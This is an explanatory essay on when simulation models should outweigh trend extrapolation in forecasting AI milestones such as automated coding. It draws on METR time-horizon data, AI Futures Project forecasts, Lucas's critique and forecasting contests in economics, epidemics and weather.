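# Simulation models and trend extrapolation in AI forecasting: when to weight one above the other

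## What trend fits and simulation models are

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. Some ask experts for their judgement, while others calculate their forecasts in one of two main ways. A trend fit is a forecast made by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, without modelling what causes the trend. A simulation model, also called a mechanistic model, computes the forecast from equations for the causes of progress, such as computing power, research labour and automation. The two methods often give dates years apart for the same event.

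Trend fits and simulation models can both be used to forecast, for example, when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a system that can do this an Automated Coder. The working test in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is whether the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

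### Extending a line to a threshold

A trend fit needs a quantity that has been measured repeatedly over time. In AI forecasting, this is usually the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

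METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure an AI agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take; it estimates the time for the rest. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve for probabilities) that gives the agent's chance of success at each human task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a professional two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always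 succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. For example, a horizon that goes from one hour to four hours in eight months has a doubling time of four months. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to extend. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 in METR's data and extended the line to horizons of a skilled person's working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000).

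The arithmetic fits on one line. With a present horizon H₀, a threshold H* and a doubling time D, the wait is

D × log₂(H* / H₀).

This projection starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, because METR regards anything longer as unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it reaches a working month after about 436 days, in mid-2027, and a working year after about 900 days, in the autumn of 2028. To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, someone still has to decide how long a horizon it needs.

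### Simulating the causes

A simulation model starts from the factors that make the horizon grow. The central quantity is usually effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a company trains with ten times the computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows thirtyfold.

The simulation then moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the program adds the chips and researchers that the modeller expects the company to have by that date. It calculates how much the AI systems available at that point speed up the researchers, and how much the faster research improves the algorithms. It then multiplies the algorithmic gain by the computation to get effective compute, and converts that into a level of capability. The forecast is the date when that level reaches the threshold.

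The feedback term is the part of the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems. Some measurements of it now exist, but they are poor. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a share it called very uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited the estimate when they brought forward their forecast for the arrival of an AI system that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. They now forecast this for 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work.

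Every simulation model has parameters, which are numbers that someone must estimate from data or choose by judgement. For example, a model might assume that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast. Because many parameters are uncertain, modellers run the simulation many times with different values. If 700 of 1,000 runs reach an Automated Coder by January 2030, they report a 70% chance. Such a set of runs is called a model ensemble, a term that also covers a set of different simulation models. Forecasters treat the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty, but they don't have to accept it. In August 2026, Halstead's own settings gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. This seemed too confident to him, so he lowered his personal estimate to 60%.

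### A scale with four steps

Few published forecasts are pure examples of either method. They sit on a scale that runs from bare lines to full simulations.

Straight extrapolation, such as the line that Malo and colleagues drew, is at one end of the range. Its only assumption about the future is that the rate of growth stays the same.

The next kind of extrapolation assumes that the trend curves. The most common assumption is superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take about 673 days, compared with 903 on the straight line. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,290 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in the autumn of 2029. The usual argument for this curve is that a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite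 horizon. The case for the curve depends mostly on that argument, because when METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A simulation anchored to a measured trend is further along. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a very small one. It assumes that the time horizon and spending on computation for research and development have both grown at constant rates. A short theoretical model then makes the growth rate of the horizon proportional to the growth rate of computation. If computation grows half as fast, a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. The AI Futures Project's simulation, the AI Futures Model, is much larger but has the same kind of anchor. The project uses the trend in time horizons, revenue or coding uplift (how many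 times faster programmers work with AI) to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Each author then weights the results from the three anchors and merges them into one forecast, which is known as forecast combination.

At one extreme, a simulation is built from inputs alone. The best-known example is the biological anchors method, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 to forecast AI with very large effects on the economy and society. The method sets its target without measuring what AI systems can do. According to the textbook chapter *Forecasting*, it estimates how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network to match the brain. It then finds the year in which somebody could afford that much computation, given falling prices, economic growth and willingness to spend.

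The biological anchors method still relies on many extrapolated trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years before levelling off, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. There are defensible grounds for classifying the method either as trend projection or separately. The chapter lists it under trend projection, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was drafted mostly by language models under human direction, puts it in a separate class of compute-centric models.

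Most AI simulations in current use are anchored to a measured trend, so models can rarely be cleanly contrasted with data. They depend on measurement for more than calibrating a parameter or two. As Lifland and his co-authors point out in their August update, nobody can define effective compute without first choosing a measure of capability, because "three times as efficient" is meaningless until one specifies what is being achieved more efficiently. Extrapolating a straight line also relies on a simple theory, that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at the same pace.

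### Inputs, structure and link

A forecast from a trend fit or a simulation model can be wrong because of its inputs, its structure, or the assumed link between the measured quantity and the event being forecast.

Inputs are the numbers that go into a forecast. Malo and colleagues give a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days for their doubling time, and in the example above that range alone moves the 2,000-hour date from March 2028 to March 2029. The starting point is less certain than the slope. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or about 480 days of progress at the fitted rate. Part of the uncertainty comes from measuring how long the tasks take people. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it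 had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Structure is the form of the curve or the equations. The straight and curved examples start from the same horizon and first doubling, so the 230 days between them come from a difference in structure. The severe case is a structural break, a change in the process behind a series that makes the past relation a poor guide to the future. If investment in chips dried up, a trend fit would still project a doubling every 129 days, because it has no term for computation. A simulation with such a term would project a slowdown, but the amount would be right only if the modeller had correctly specified how computation affects the horizon.

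The link is the step from "the horizon is 2,000 hours" to "the company no longer needs its programmers". METR warns that this step needs care. Its tasks resemble what a new hire or an outside contractor could do without knowing the project, and they come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further, arguing that measurements on such unrealistic tasks reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong as a verdict on the trend itself, which could still be an accurate record of the tasks METR set. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports the objection to the link with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that systems there manage far shorter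 tasks than the benchmark would suggest, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on an extension of METR's chart. Lifland and his co-authors concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In the worked example, setting the threshold at a working year instead of a working month moves the forecast fifteen months later.

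Forecasters can move error from one part of a forecast to another by changing what they measure. This is roughly what the AI Futures Project did in August 2026, when it came to prefer coding uplift as its measure. The simplest version of its method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the full simulation, adds less than four months. The link between the measure and the milestone is now much firmer, but the inputs are worse because nobody knows today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With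 the same formula, a current uplift of 4 gives a date in autumn 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

Forecast revisions often change both the trend and the link from the trend to the predicted milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time (4 months, down from 5.5) and a lower required 80% horizon (one year, down from three). Of these two changes, only the first came from new measurements. The required horizon is part of the link, and measuring the trend doesn't help estimate it.

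A simulation can correct structural errors. But if its author anchors it to the time horizon, any errors in the horizon data carry over into the simulation, and someone still has to choose which horizon counts as success.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration and the Brier score are two measures of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and have different Brier scores. For example, a forecaster who always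 says 50% about events that happen half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, while one who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

Both measures need a set of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The first Automated Coder can arrive only once, and may never arrive, so forecasts of its arrival can be checked against at most one event.

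A hindcast tests a forecasting method without waiting for new data. The tester gives the method only the data up to a past date and compares its forecast with what followed. If a line fitted to data up to the end of 2023 gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for the end of 2024, and the measured value is 40, the hindcast was 50% too high. Malo and colleagues ran this kind of test by fitting their trend only to models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025 and comparing the line with later models. A hindcast gives evidence about the inputs and, over a short span, the structure. It can't test the link between time horizons and an Automated Coder, because the later data are only more time horizons and no Automated Coder has existed yet.

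## The theory: when a model should beat a trend

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show on its own whether trend fits or simulation models deserve more weight, so part of the case for each comes from theory. Economists worked out most of this theory while trying to forecast inflation, output and unemployment.

### Lucas on fitted relations

The best-known argument against relying on a fitted relation once conditions change comes from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas criticized how economists used large systems of equations to simulate a national economy. Economists estimated the parameters from past data, then compared policies by changing, say, the tax rate and running the equations forward with the same parameters. Lucas objected that the parameters reflect decisions by people and firms, who act on what they expect policy to be. If the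 policy changes, their expectations change, and so do the parameters.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by implicitly assuming that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to lapse have a reason to buy while it lasts, so a temporary credit has a larger effect. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the figure.

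His other main example is the Phillips curve, the observed relation between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's account, a producer who sees the price of her own goods rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising, so she produces more. While average inflation is steady, an economist who fits a curve to the data finds a stable trade-off in which higher inflation goes with higher output. If the government then raises inflation permanently to exploit the trade-off, producers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears.

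Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of fitted equations, which forecasters improved by adjusting the equations in response to recent errors. But he thought that over longer periods, ignoring the systematic reasons why parameters change would lead to "large, unpredictable errors".

Lucas's critique supports simulation models less than it may seem to, because the equation systems he criticised were themselves simulation models. He proposed instead models in which the parameters of behaviour depend on the policy, but even these would work only for policies that follow a stable rule everyone understands. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

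### Two ways the AI trend could break

The equivalent worry in AI is that the time-horizon trend comes from years in which spending on computation also grew quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives what would follow if that growth slowed. The time horizon depends on effective compute, in which A stands for the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computation (E):

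dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of computation, as long as training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research computation. A forecaster can get the ratio by dividing past horizon growth by past computation growth, without estimating λ or β.

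The paper applies this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which computation grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

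The evidence for the model is limited. If it is right, AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of computation should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against computation on logarithmic scales. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and other forecasting models could predict the same pattern. The model's dates are also outdated, because they assume a doubling time of seven months. At the more recent figure of 129 days, the one-month horizon arrives in mid-2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to delay it.

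AI systems taking over research would counteract a slowdown in computation. The main version of the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. An appendix adds researchers' labour and attributes a share α of algorithmic progress to it. For illustration, we can count the work of AI systems as labour and set α to one half and λ/β to 1. Halving the growth of computation then slows the growth of the horizon by three-eighths, but only by one-eighth if the growth of labour doubles at the same time. A forecaster with reasonable values for α and the growth of AI labour can use a simulation to distinguish these two cases.

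Lucas's objection applies to this simulation too. Its constants come from years when computation was growing fast. If chips became scarce, AI companies would probably divide them differently between training and experiments, and move researchers to work that saves computation. The past ratio between horizon growth and computation growth might then no longer hold.

### Why a correct model can forecast worse

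The first argument for trend fits is the bias–variance trade-off. A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of unavoidable noise, the square of its bias (its average error), and its variance (how much it would change if estimated from different samples). Adding a real cause to a model removes bias but increases variance, because it adds a parameter to estimate. Suppose research automation adds 0.3 doublings a year to the trend, but our estimate of this effect has a standard error of 0.5. Leaving the effect out adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error in the yearly growth rate, while including it adds 0.5² = 0.25, so the forecast is better without it. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) makes the general point that a wrongly specified model can forecast better than the true one when the data are too limited to estimate the parameters precisely.

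The second argument concerns structural breaks. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) summarises a theory of forecasting for economies that shift without warning and models that are wrong in unknown ways. Clements and Hendry find that the most damaging break is a location shift, a change in the average around which a series moves.

Castle and colleagues show why by imagining a researcher who knows exactly how a series worked up to today. Her equation is a constant, θ, plus the effects of other variables, measured as deviations from their averages, plus noise. If θ changes to θ*, her forecasts are wrong by θ* − θ on average until she revises the constant. If the effects and averages of all the other variables change but θ doesn't, her forecasts become less precise but remain right on average. Even though she knew the true process up to the break, a crude rule,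 such as predicting that the next change will equal the last one, can do better because it picks up the new level within a period or two.

Clements and Hendry use British money holdings as an example. In 1984, banks began to pay interest on accounts that people could draw on at any time, which made it cheaper to hold money there. An equation that had been stable for almost a decade then predicted falls in real money holdings during their fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside its 95% intervals. The same equation, rewritten to forecast from recent changes, did not have this bias.

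The equation failed because it had no term for the interest on the new accounts, and Clements and Hendry accept that its breakdown depends on whether the forecaster updates the interest-rate variable for the new law. Supporters of simulation can conclude that an adaptive rule is a good defence against causes the modeller has missed, but helps less with a cause she knows about and can measure.

Adaptive rules can also be less accurate when there is no location shift, a drawback that Castle and colleagues compare to an insurance premium. They forecast annual growth in UK output one quarter ahead through the recession that began in 2008. A standard multi-variable model had a typical error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for its adaptive version and 1.2 for a crude rule that extended the latest change in growth. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where there was no location shift,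 the standard model did better, with an error of 0.9 points compared with 1.1 for its adaptive version.

It also matters how often the forecaster can restart from new data. Clements and Hendry describe a study in which Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen compared the Norwegian central bank's model with simple rules. Over a single period of twelve quarters, the bank's model was the most accurate and the most adaptive rule was the least accurate. When they split the period into three and restarted the forecasts each time, the most adaptive rule was the most accurate. Clements and Hendry don't claim to be able to foresee a break, so adaptive rules help only with forecasts made after one. They can help someone who forecasts time horizons every few months, but they can't correct a date for the Automated Coder published today if a break comes in 2028.

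### A condition for preferring the model

A derivation with invented numbers illustrates how large a model's errors can be before the trend fit becomes the better choice. It starts from the random walk with drift, which *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied to the costs of 53 technologies. Each year the series moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus random noise. The noise accumulates because each year starts from wherever the previous one ended.

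Let the series be the time horizon, counted in doublings, and let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly noise. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the changes over the past m years, so her estimate has a variance of σ²/m. On the day of the forecast, the true drift shifts by δ, which is zero if there is no break. After h years, the noise has contributed σ²h to the expected squared error. The error in the drift has built up every year, so it contributes in proportion to h². With E[δ²] for the average of δ² over all the possibilities, the trend fit's expected squared error is

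σ²h + h²(σ²/m + E[δ²]).

Now take a simulation model that includes the shift but gets the new drift wrong, with an expected squared error of v². Its forecast has an expected squared error of

σ²h + h²v².

The noise is the same for both, so the model wins when

v² < σ²/m + E[δ²].

Suppose σ is 0.5 doublings a year, the forecaster has four years of data, and there is a 30% chance of a shift of one doubling a year. The right-hand side is 0.0625 + 0.3 = 0.3625, so the model wins if v is below about 0.60. For a horizon that now doubles every 129 days, or 2.8 times a year, a v of 0.60 is like forecasting a future doubling time of 129 days when the true figure could easily be 105 or 165. With no chance of a break, v would have to be below 0.25, so most of the model's room for error comes from the possibility that the trend will break.

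The condition does not depend on the forecast period h. A longer period widens the gap between the two methods, but it changes which is better only if it changes the chance of a break, as it usually does. If the chance is 10% a year, it is 27% over three years, and the largest v at which the model is still better rises from 0.40 to 0.58. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because a break that comes late has less time to affect the outcome.

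The derivation also assumes that the drift shifts at most once, immediately and permanently, and that the noise is independent from year to year. It assumes that both forecasts start from the same level and that neither forecaster updates. The condition covers only error in the time horizon, so it doesn't apply to the link between a time horizon and an Automated Coder.

Without the assumption about updating, there is again a case for adaptive rules. One year after a shift of one doubling a year, a four-year average still contains three years at the old rate, so its drift is off by 0.75 on average and has an expected squared error of 0.625. Using only the latest year reduces that error to 0.25. Had there been no shift, the latest year alone would have done worse, with an error of 0.25 against 0.0625 for the four-year average. Once a break is visible in the data, a simulation therefore has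 to beat the adaptive forecast, which requires v to be below 0.50.

### Confidence inside the model

The condition depends on v, and a modeller who estimates v from the spread of her own simulation runs will usually underestimate it. Thompson and Smith (2019) explain why in *Escape from model-land*. In model-land, their name for a hypothetical world where the model's equations are correct, the share of runs that reach a result is the probability of that result. They argue that anyone who uses that share as a real-world probability is making an unstated judgement that the model's structure is perfect.

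They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment as an example of how large the correction can be. The panel took the range that contained 90% of its models' results for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true spread is about 1.7 times the spread of the models. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to AI simulations, but it would reverse the worked example. A model whose runs suggested a v of 0.40 would have a real v of 0.68 and would lose to the trend.

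Part of the correction is for what Thompson and Smith call Big Surprises, events that a model can't produce. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, which may well have been unable to produce a banking collapse like that of 2007–08. Thompson and Smith don't think that adding the missing part afterwards makes the next forecast trustworthy. Extra detail can even make a model less accurate.

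Thompson and Smith also warn that small errors in a model's structure grow. In chaotic systems such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions can lead to a completely different outcome, which is known as the butterfly effect. Modellers can allow for this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. A slightly wrong equation has a similar result, which Thompson calls the hawkmoth effect, but varying the starting points doesn't correct for it.

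The mathematics behind the hawkmoth effect concerns chaotic systems, so the result doesn't apply directly to most AI simulations, which are fairly smooth growth equations. But structural errors in these simulations still compound. In the earlier superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. If each were 10% longer instead, the two curves would be 26 days apart after two doublings, a gap nobody could detect in the data, and about eighteen months apart after seven.

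In the condition, v then grows with the length of the forecast. With a 10% yearly chance of a break, a model whose v rises from 0.3 at one year to 0.6 at three years would beat the trend at one year and narrowly lose at three. A longer forecast helps the model only if its errors grow more slowly than the chance of a break.

Thompson and Smith accept two grounds for trusting a model. For what they call weather-like tasks, forecasters can test the model repeatedly on outcomes that were not used to build it. These tests show where a model stops being useful. For example, a detailed weather forecast for a date next year is less informative than the historical range of temperatures for that time of year. For climate-like tasks, where the outcome comes too late to test the model, they rely on expert judgement of how closely the model resembles the world, with the judgement and its limits stated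 openly. Forecasting the time horizon a few months ahead is close to a weather-like task, since companies release several models a year, while forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder is a climate-like one.

### Few data and expected breaks

AI forecasters have a few years of data and good reasons to expect the trend to break. The shortage of data makes the estimated drift less certain, but this doesn't favour a simulation anchored to the same trend, because its forecast has the same uncertainty. If w is the model's typical error about the shift alone, and this error is independent of the error in the drift, then v² = σ²/m + w². The σ²/m terms on both sides of the condition cancel, leaving w² < E[δ²]. An anchored simulation therefore beats the trend only if it predicts the shift better than the assumption that nothing will change. In the worked example, w must be below about 0.55.

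If every likely break is in the same direction, a forecaster can correct the trend without a simulation. For example, a forecaster who expects a 30% chance of an extra doubling a year can add 0.3 to the trend's growth rate, which gives a w of 0.46. In AI the breaks could go either way, since slower growth in computation would lower the rate and automated research would raise it. If the two are equally likely and equally large, the average shift is zero, so this correction doesn't help, and a simulation has to show which break will come and when.

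Castle and colleagues list six requirements for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, information about it must exist, and the forecaster must have that information in time. The model must already use the information, the forecaster needs a workable way to choose the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful.

A slowdown in computation comes closer to meeting these requirements than research automation does. AI companies plan their spending years ahead, and a simulation can use the plans that become public as an input. The choice of model is the weak point, because more than one fits the Llama and Qwen results. With research automation, forecasters can be fairly confident about the direction of the break, but the few measurements of the feedback term are too imprecise to show how large the break will be or when it will come. In theory, then, a simulation deserves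 more weight when it shows a slowdown after a known cut in computation than when it shows an acceleration in a particular year.

Some questions can only be answered with a model. A trend fit can't show how AI progress would change if a government limited the supply of chips, however accurate its past forecasts. Lucas thought that success in short-term forecasting was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a policy. Clements and Hendry agree, and add that a model that has forecast badly may still predict those effects correctly.

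## Scored contests outside AI: business, technology costs, weather and epidemics

Forecasters in other fields have tested causal models and fitted trends against thousands, sometimes millions, of known outcomes. Their results show when knowing the causes has made forecasts more accurate, and how much that finding can depend on the scoring method.

### Business series

The M competitions, led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, compare methods of extending a series of past values. Entrants receive the early part of each series, and the organisers score their forecasts against the rest. The fourth competition, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. In *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, also published by the university, the organisers report that only 50 of the 248 participants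 submitted forecasts and prediction intervals for every series, and that combinations of methods took most of the top places.

A hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods won. Second place went to a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, in which another machine-learning algorithm chose the weights. Both also got their 95% prediction intervals about right. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods, and only one beat a rule that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season.

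These results fit the bias–variance trade-off, since a single short series contains little information about the many parameters of a flexible method. They don't support a general preference for simple methods, because the two best entries were both complicated. Neural networks and decision trees did well in contests on the data-science platform Kaggle, which supplied daily or weekly series and often outside information. Training one model on many series at once usually helped in these contests.

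M4 is weak evidence about causal models because its entrants had little data besides past values. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes the next contest, which covered retail sales and added explanatory variables. For AI forecasters, M4 is mostly useful as evidence about how to fit a trend. METR's time horizon is a single short series, so a complex curve fitted to it alone is likely to forecast worse than a simple one.

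### Technology costs

The closest parallel to an AI trend is probably the falling cost of other technologies, which forecasters also extrapolate exponentially over several years. They use two standard rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is a trend fit in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law adds a cause by assuming that producers learn from experience, so cost falls by a fixed percentage each time their total production to date doubles.

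Nagy and colleagues tested such rules on past data in 2013. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind", as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew in proportion to the length of the forecast, at about 2.5% a year. They concluded that technological progress can be forecast.

Some arithmetic explains why the two rules came so close. Under Wright's law, cost C depends on total production P as

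C ∝ P^(−w),

where w measures how fast producers learn. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, then C also falls exponentially, at the rate w × g, which is Moore's law. Suppose total production grows by 25% a year and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Production then doubles about every 3.1 years and cost falls by about 7% a year, so both rules give the same forecast. They differ only when production changes pace. If its growth drops to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%.

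*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the trend fit and the causal rule rarely disagree. In the vast majority of its test forecasts, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. When the trend fit was badly wrong, the causal rule usually was too, so using the causal rule gave little protection against large errors, and averaging the two forecasts would not have helped much.

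AI forecasters have the same difficulty with computation. Time horizons and spending on computation have risen together over time, so the past trend alone can't show whether computation drives the horizon. The Llama and Qwen comparison helps isolate the effect of computation because it compares models that used similar algorithms but different amounts of computation. A causal rule also needs a forecast of the cause. Someone who uses Wright's law to forecast cost has to predict production first, and any error in that prediction carries over into the cost forecast.

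Research on technology costs also shows how quickly a trend fit loses accuracy. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates for their 53 technologies and found that one formula described the errors well for many technologies and many lengths of forecast. In its simplest form, it is the previous section's expected squared error for a trend fit without a break (h is the number of years ahead, m the years of data and σ the yearly noise):

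σ² × (h + h²/m).

With five years of data, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 1.1σ after one year, 3.2σ after five and 5.5σ after ten. The two terms are equal when h = m, which is when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope is the larger part of the error. A forecast fitted to AI data since 2023 would reach that point in about 2030.

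The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few years. With m years of data, this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For five years the factor is 2, so an interval that ignores it is too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. For three years the expression has no finite value. METR's series has somewhat more information than one data point a year would give, because companies release several models a year, but an AI trend fit with a narrow interval for the 2030s should still arouse suspicion.

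Farmer and Lafond's result lets a forecaster check a trend fit's stated uncertainty against 53 technologies, not only the one she is forecasting. Simulations of AI progress can't be checked this way. The check doesn't cover a technology that speeds up its own development, unless some of the 53 did so to a similar degree.

### Epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, teams using trend fits and teams using causal models competed on the same questions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts of reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022, it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Some models estimated how policies would affect people's behaviour and the spread of the virus, while others assumed that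 current trends would continue.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths, covering 79 weeks and 55 places, including every state and the country as a whole. Accuracy varied widely between models, and a single model could do well on some occasions and badly on others. The Hub's forecast, which combined all the eligible models each week, was more accurate than any contributing model.

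Epidemiologists know a lot about how infections spread, but the course of a pandemic also depends on what people and governments do. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Cramer and colleagues point out that forecasts can also affect the outcome, because a frightening one may lead people to stay at home. Lucas made a similar point about firms that respond to expected policy.

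The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every way the situation might change, but most models assumed a particular course for policy, behaviour and the virus itself. AI simulations often make similar assumptions. For example, Lifland and his co-authors forecast a date that applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If somebody does, a later arrival wouldn't show that the simulation was wrong, and the forecast would be hard to score.

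Influenza forecasters have had more practice, because the disease returns every year. In the 2017/18 season, 22 teams entered the US government's forecasting challenge. Four of them combined 21 models into one forecast, choosing the weights that made it most accurate on past seasons. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* reports that the combined forecast came second in the challenge and did better, on average, than each of its 21 component models and a simple average of all the models submitted.

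That season had one of the largest outbreaks in 15 years, so weights learned from past seasons still worked in an unusual one. AI forecasters have no equivalent of past seasons, so they can't learn how much to trust each model in this way.

### Physics against learned weather models

Weather forecasting offers the best case for simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called HRES, which starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for how it will change. The centre also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. Meteorologists can check each forecast within days, and the same equations apply in record-breaking weather.

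In the past few years, learned models have begun to compete with these systems. Developers train a neural network on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead. Repeating this step gives a forecast for ten days or more. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a single forecast this way, while the company's GenCast produces an ensemble.

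Although these networks don't extend a curve, and so aren't strictly trend fits, they share the weakness that Lucas saw in fitted relations. A relation found in past weather may not hold in new conditions. The networks also depend on physical models. ERA5 is partly the output of one, and most learned models still need a physical system to estimate the atmosphere's starting state.

Learned weather models have overtaken physics-based models on routine scores. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, over land in 2020. GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models did better than HRES on wind.

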